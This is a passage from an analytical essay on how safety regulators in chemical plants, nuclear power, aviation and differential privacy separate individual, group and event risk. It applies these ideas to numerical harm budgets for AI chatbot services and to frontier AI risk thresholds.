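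The individual limit and the accident limit restrict different dangers. Suppose a chemical works has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of the 5,000 people living nearby. If the residents share the risk equally, each has a 2 in a million chance per year of being killed by it. That is one-fiftieth of the individual limit, but the works is at the accident limit. Suppose instead that the explosion would kill only the family in a cottage beside the fence. Each of them would face a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the individual limit, but the explosion would kill too few people for the accident limit to apply.

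Regulators can extend the accident limit to other sizes with an FN-curve, a graph of the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. A steeper limit reflects a stronger aversion to large accidents. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency were inversely proportional to N, accidents with 500 or more deaths would be permitted once in 50,000 years, but if it were inversely proportional to the square of N, they would be permitted only once in 500,000 years.

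HSE's starting point came from a political judgement about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed studies of the installations, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so there is no reason to think it suits AI.

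The accident limit has also been weaker in practice than the individual one. The regulator later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. Yet according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers such sites, the policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. HSE only expected operators to take affordable measures voluntarily.

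### The area around a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has goals for individuals and for society, but its numbers do not limit how many people may die. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it settled on them in 1986. In words, the goals are that a plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. The commission added two numerical objectives:

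- For an average individual within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first objective is 1 in 2 million. If cancer kills 2 in 1,000, the second is 1 in 500,000.

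The risk a limit permits depends on the averaging distance as much as on the percentage. The 1982 and 1983 versions averaged the cancer risk over 50 miles. If people were spread evenly around a plant and all the added risk fell within 10 miles, averaging over 50 miles would permit 25 times as much risk near the plant as averaging over 10 miles, because the larger circle contains 25 times as many people. The commission chose 10 miles because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within that distance. With people spread evenly, a 10-mile average could still permit 100 times the stated risk within a mile of the plant if nobody farther away were exposed.

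An average also requires at least one person to average over. If no one lives within a mile of a plant, the NRC assumes that one person lives a mile from the boundary. Otherwise, a plant in an empty area would automatically meet the first objective, however dangerous it was.

In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective was really an individual goal, because it did not depend on the number of people affected. The same annual risk of 1 in 500,000 means an expected 0.002 deaths a year around a plant with 1,000 neighbours and two around a plant with a million.

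The committee's own 1980 proposal set separate limits for dangerous conditions inside the reactor, for the most exposed individuals and for society as a whole. It also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. Applied as an exponent, this makes 1,000 early deaths in one accident count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. The 1986 objectives used an average individual instead of the most exposed one and dropped the extra weight.

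Averaging over time can also hide brief periods of high risk. NRC (1998) noted that the objectives use annual averages, although the risk can be much higher while a plant is in a temporary configuration. If a reactor spends 1% of the year in a state that is 50 times as risky as normal, its average risk for the year is only about 50% above normal.

### The average flight and a particular flight

Aviation regulators have separate names for these two kinds of risk. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airliners, limits the average probability of a failure per flight hour, taken over the whole life of every aircraft of the type. The permitted probability falls as the effects get worse, from about 1 in 100,000 for a major failure to 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would kill more than one person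 and usually destroy the aircraft.

The flight hour is a suitable unit for a fleet whose aircraft fly for different lengths of time. If 2,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure at the catastrophic limit is expected to occur 0.12 times over the life of the fleet. But the limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so a design with more ways to fail may have a higher total risk.

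The FAA therefore adds a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so two backup systems that rely on the same faulty component do not satisfy the rule.

Two independent failures can endanger a particular flight if the first is hidden. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that helped control its thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing. A short circuit then caused a reverser to deploy in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a 2022 proposal for new rules, uses this accident to explain "specific risk", the risk on a given flight because of a condition present on that flight. Average risk is the risk on a typical flight across all aircraft of the same model.

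The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection against faults is impractical, and must also meet two limits. The chance that a hidden fault is present, added up over all the hidden faults that could combine with a given second failure, must be at most 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden fault is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.

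These three invented designs have the same average risk of 1 in a billion per flight hour:

| Chance that the hidden fault is present | Chance of the second failure per hour | Result under the 2024 limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, because a flight with the hidden fault is too dangerous |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Fails, because too many flights have the hidden fault |
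| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Passes both |

More frequent checks can fix the second design. If a hidden fault arises once in 100,000 flight hours, a check every 100 hours keeps the chance that it is present to at most 1 in 1,000.

The FAA had first proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this could be burdensome for faults that are dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance as one possible way to comply.

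An AI service can also have hidden faults. If the monitor that should stop an agent from leaking data has failed unnoticed for one customer, a single mistake by the agent can leak that customer's data, even though the average over all customers may be excellent.

### Privacy budgets for events and for users

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose data contribute to published statistics. It limits how much one unit of data can affect what is published. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one unit, and M is a method that adds random noise before publishing a result. The method satisfies the guarantee if, for every set S of possible results,

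P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Practitioners call ε a privacy budget, because the values for successive publications add up.

The unit can be a single event, such as one message, or everything that one user has contributed. If the budget ε applies to each event, a user with k messages gets a guarantee of only kε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular message is in the data. Seeing the published result can raise this to at most 52.5%. If the outsider wants to know whether all 50 messages from one user are in the data, the guarantee is only 50 × 0.1, or 5, and the probability can rise from 50% to 99.3%.

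For example, a chatbot operator might publish the number of messages about self-harm. To protect each message with an ε of 0.1, it can add noise with a standard deviation of about 14. This noise would hide one message but not 50 messages from one user. Giving the same protection to a user with up to 50 messages would take noise with a standard deviation of about 707.

The operator could instead count at most five messages from each user, which would reduce the necessary noise to about 71. But the published total would understate the distress of the people who sent the most messages, just as the crime survey understated repeated assaults when analysts capped them at five.

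### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

By contrast, Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Companies that set thresholds based them on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. The EU's AI Act set stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a precise compute threshold that measures the size of a training run rather than harm.

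A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. If this limit applies to each release, the total added risk can still grow as releases accumulate. For example, if each release may add 0.01 percentage points to the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon, 50 releases across the industry could add half a percentage point.

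Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They also warned that a risk threshold could give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. In the same year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capability instead of probability.

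Many of the numbers published since then give the size of a disaster without a frequency. For example, California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. HSE's accident limit also starts from 50 deaths, but it limits how often such an accident may happen. Without a frequency, a developer can tell which disasters matter but not how small their probability has to be.

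xAI, which makes Grok, did publish a rate. Its August 2025 risk framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, in tests. The unit is the query, so the limit gives little protection against persistence. If a model answered 5% of such queries independently, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one answer.

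Little seems to have changed by 2026. Developers still rely mainly on capability thresholds, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models allows but does not require companies to use risk estimates alongside capabilities. Gomez and colleagues proposed tolerances for continuing harm from chatbots, but left others to set the levels. No frontier developer appears to have published a budget with separate numerical limits for people, groups and events.

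### A budget for the three patterns

Such a budget is easy to write for the service with 1 million users and 1,000 harmful steps a month. Suppose the failures in pattern A have 1,000 separate causes, a different fault harms each of the 50 users in pattern B, and a single bad update causes all the harm in pattern C. The limits below are illustrative, and bold marks a breach.

| Monthly limit | A: scattered | B: repeated | C: one deployment, one day |
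|---|---|---|---|
| Per episode: harm in at most 80 conversations per million | **100** | 50 | **100** |
| Per person: at most 5 harmful steps | 1 | **20** | 1 |
| Per group: at most 1% of users harmed in any deployment or other listed group | 0.1% | 0.01% | **10%** |
| Per event: at most 200 people harmed by one cause | 1 | 1 | **1,000** |

Only the episode limit rules out pattern A, where no person, deployment or event stands out, and only the cap per person rules out pattern B. Pattern C breaches three of the four limits. With 750 harmful steps instead of 1,000, patterns A and C would each have harm in 75 conversations per million, which is within the episode limit. Pattern C would still harm 7.5% of one operator's customers and 750 people in one event. Pattern A would meet all four limits, so the budget would permit its harm.

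The group and event limits overlap in pattern C, but each can catch failures that the other misses. If the same update harmed ten people in each of the 100 deployments, it would harm only 0.1% of users in each deployment, and the group limit would miss the failure. If unrelated faults harmed 1,000 customers of one operator over the month, the event limit would miss those faults.

The extra limits can't replace the average either. A cap of five harmful steps per person would permit 5 million harmful steps if everyone reached it. A ceiling of 1% in every deployment would permit harm to 10,000 people. The event limit would permit harm to any number of people, as long as no single cause affected more than 200.

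An operator can enforce some of these limits before the month ends. In pattern B, suspending the service for each user after the fifth harmful step prevents 750 of the 1,000 harmful steps. In pattern C, the group limit takes effect after 100 people have been harmed, 1% of the deployment's 10,000 users, and the event limit after 200. Withdrawing the update at the group limit would spare 900 people, if the operator could detect the harm that quickly. In pattern A, the episode limit takes effect much later, after about 24 days, when the service reaches its allowance of 800 harmful conversations. The operator then has to make the whole service stricter or suspend it, because there is no particular fault to repair.

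### The cost of more limits

Each additional limit creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose every user has a 0.1% monthly risk of harm, and the operator applies the 1% ceiling to 1,000 groups of 50 users. One harmed user is 2% of a group, which breaches the ceiling. Each group has a 4.9% chance of at least one harmed user, so the operator should expect about 49 alarms a month, even though every group has the same risk.

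Requiring at least three harmed users before an alarm would cut this to about one false alarm every four years. But the alarm would then miss a group in which two people suffered harm every month, which is four times the ceiling, unless the operator also added up several months. Raising the minimum group size has a similar drawback, since the smallest groups lose their protection.

The cap per person depends on a classifier that may be wrong. Suppose it falsely flags one step in 1,000, independently, and five flags in a month suspend the service. About two in a million users with 200 steps a month would be suspended by mistake. A user with 2,000 steps has a 5% chance of losing the service each month without suffering any harm. Suspension could harm someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis, so it may be better for the operator to review the account or switch the user to a safer model.

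Limits can also conflict. Releasing each update to a few users first is a good way to meet the event limit, but those users bear the risk for everyone else. Suppose a company makes 30 updates a year, each with a 5% chance of a fault that harms a tenth of the people who receive it before the company notices. If it starts with 2,000 users, a faulty update harms about 200 people, the most the event limit permits. If the same 2,000 people always go first, each can expect 0.15 harms a year from these trials. If the company chooses 2,000 at random each time, each of the million users can expect 0.0003. The expected total is the same, but harm to the fixed group exceeds the 1% ceiling whenever an update is faulty.

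Random selection largely solves this problem, although Keeney's theorem shows that a preference for equal risks can conflict with a preference for fewer disasters. The company could also ask for volunteers and allow them a higher ceiling. HSE similarly tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them.

HSE's framework also suggests that the operator should first meet the limits for each person, group and event, then reduce total harm as far as is reasonably practicable. This order protects individuals even when a different arrangement would cause less total harm, so someone who cares only about the total would reject it.

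The extra limits also require more data than the episode rate does. The operator has to keep a count for each account and trace failures to their causes, and group limits may require sensitive information, such as users' ethnicity or health. To protect people who are not users, like the schoolteacher in the abusive messages, the operator would have to recognise the same person across other people's conversations, which is much more intrusive.

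Differential privacy can protect the figures an operator publishes, but it works best for large groups. If each user belongs to one deployment and is counted at most once, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each deployment's count gives an ε of 1. This noise hardly affects a check on whether more than 100 of a deployment's 10,000 users suffered harm. In a group of 50, where a single harmed user breaches the ceiling, it would make the check useless.

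Someone also has to decide which groups get a ceiling. An operator that chooses the groups itself could combine Welsh speakers with all other British users, much as a 50-mile circle combines a plant's neighbours with people who face little risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and the same argument applies to choosing groups. They also note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places with vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

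A regulator could require such a list before an operator sees its results, so that the operator could not choose groups that happen to pass. But the list will miss groups nobody thought of, such as the users a chatbot targeted because they liked red. Reports from affected people could reveal some of these groups, and the regulator could add them for the next period.
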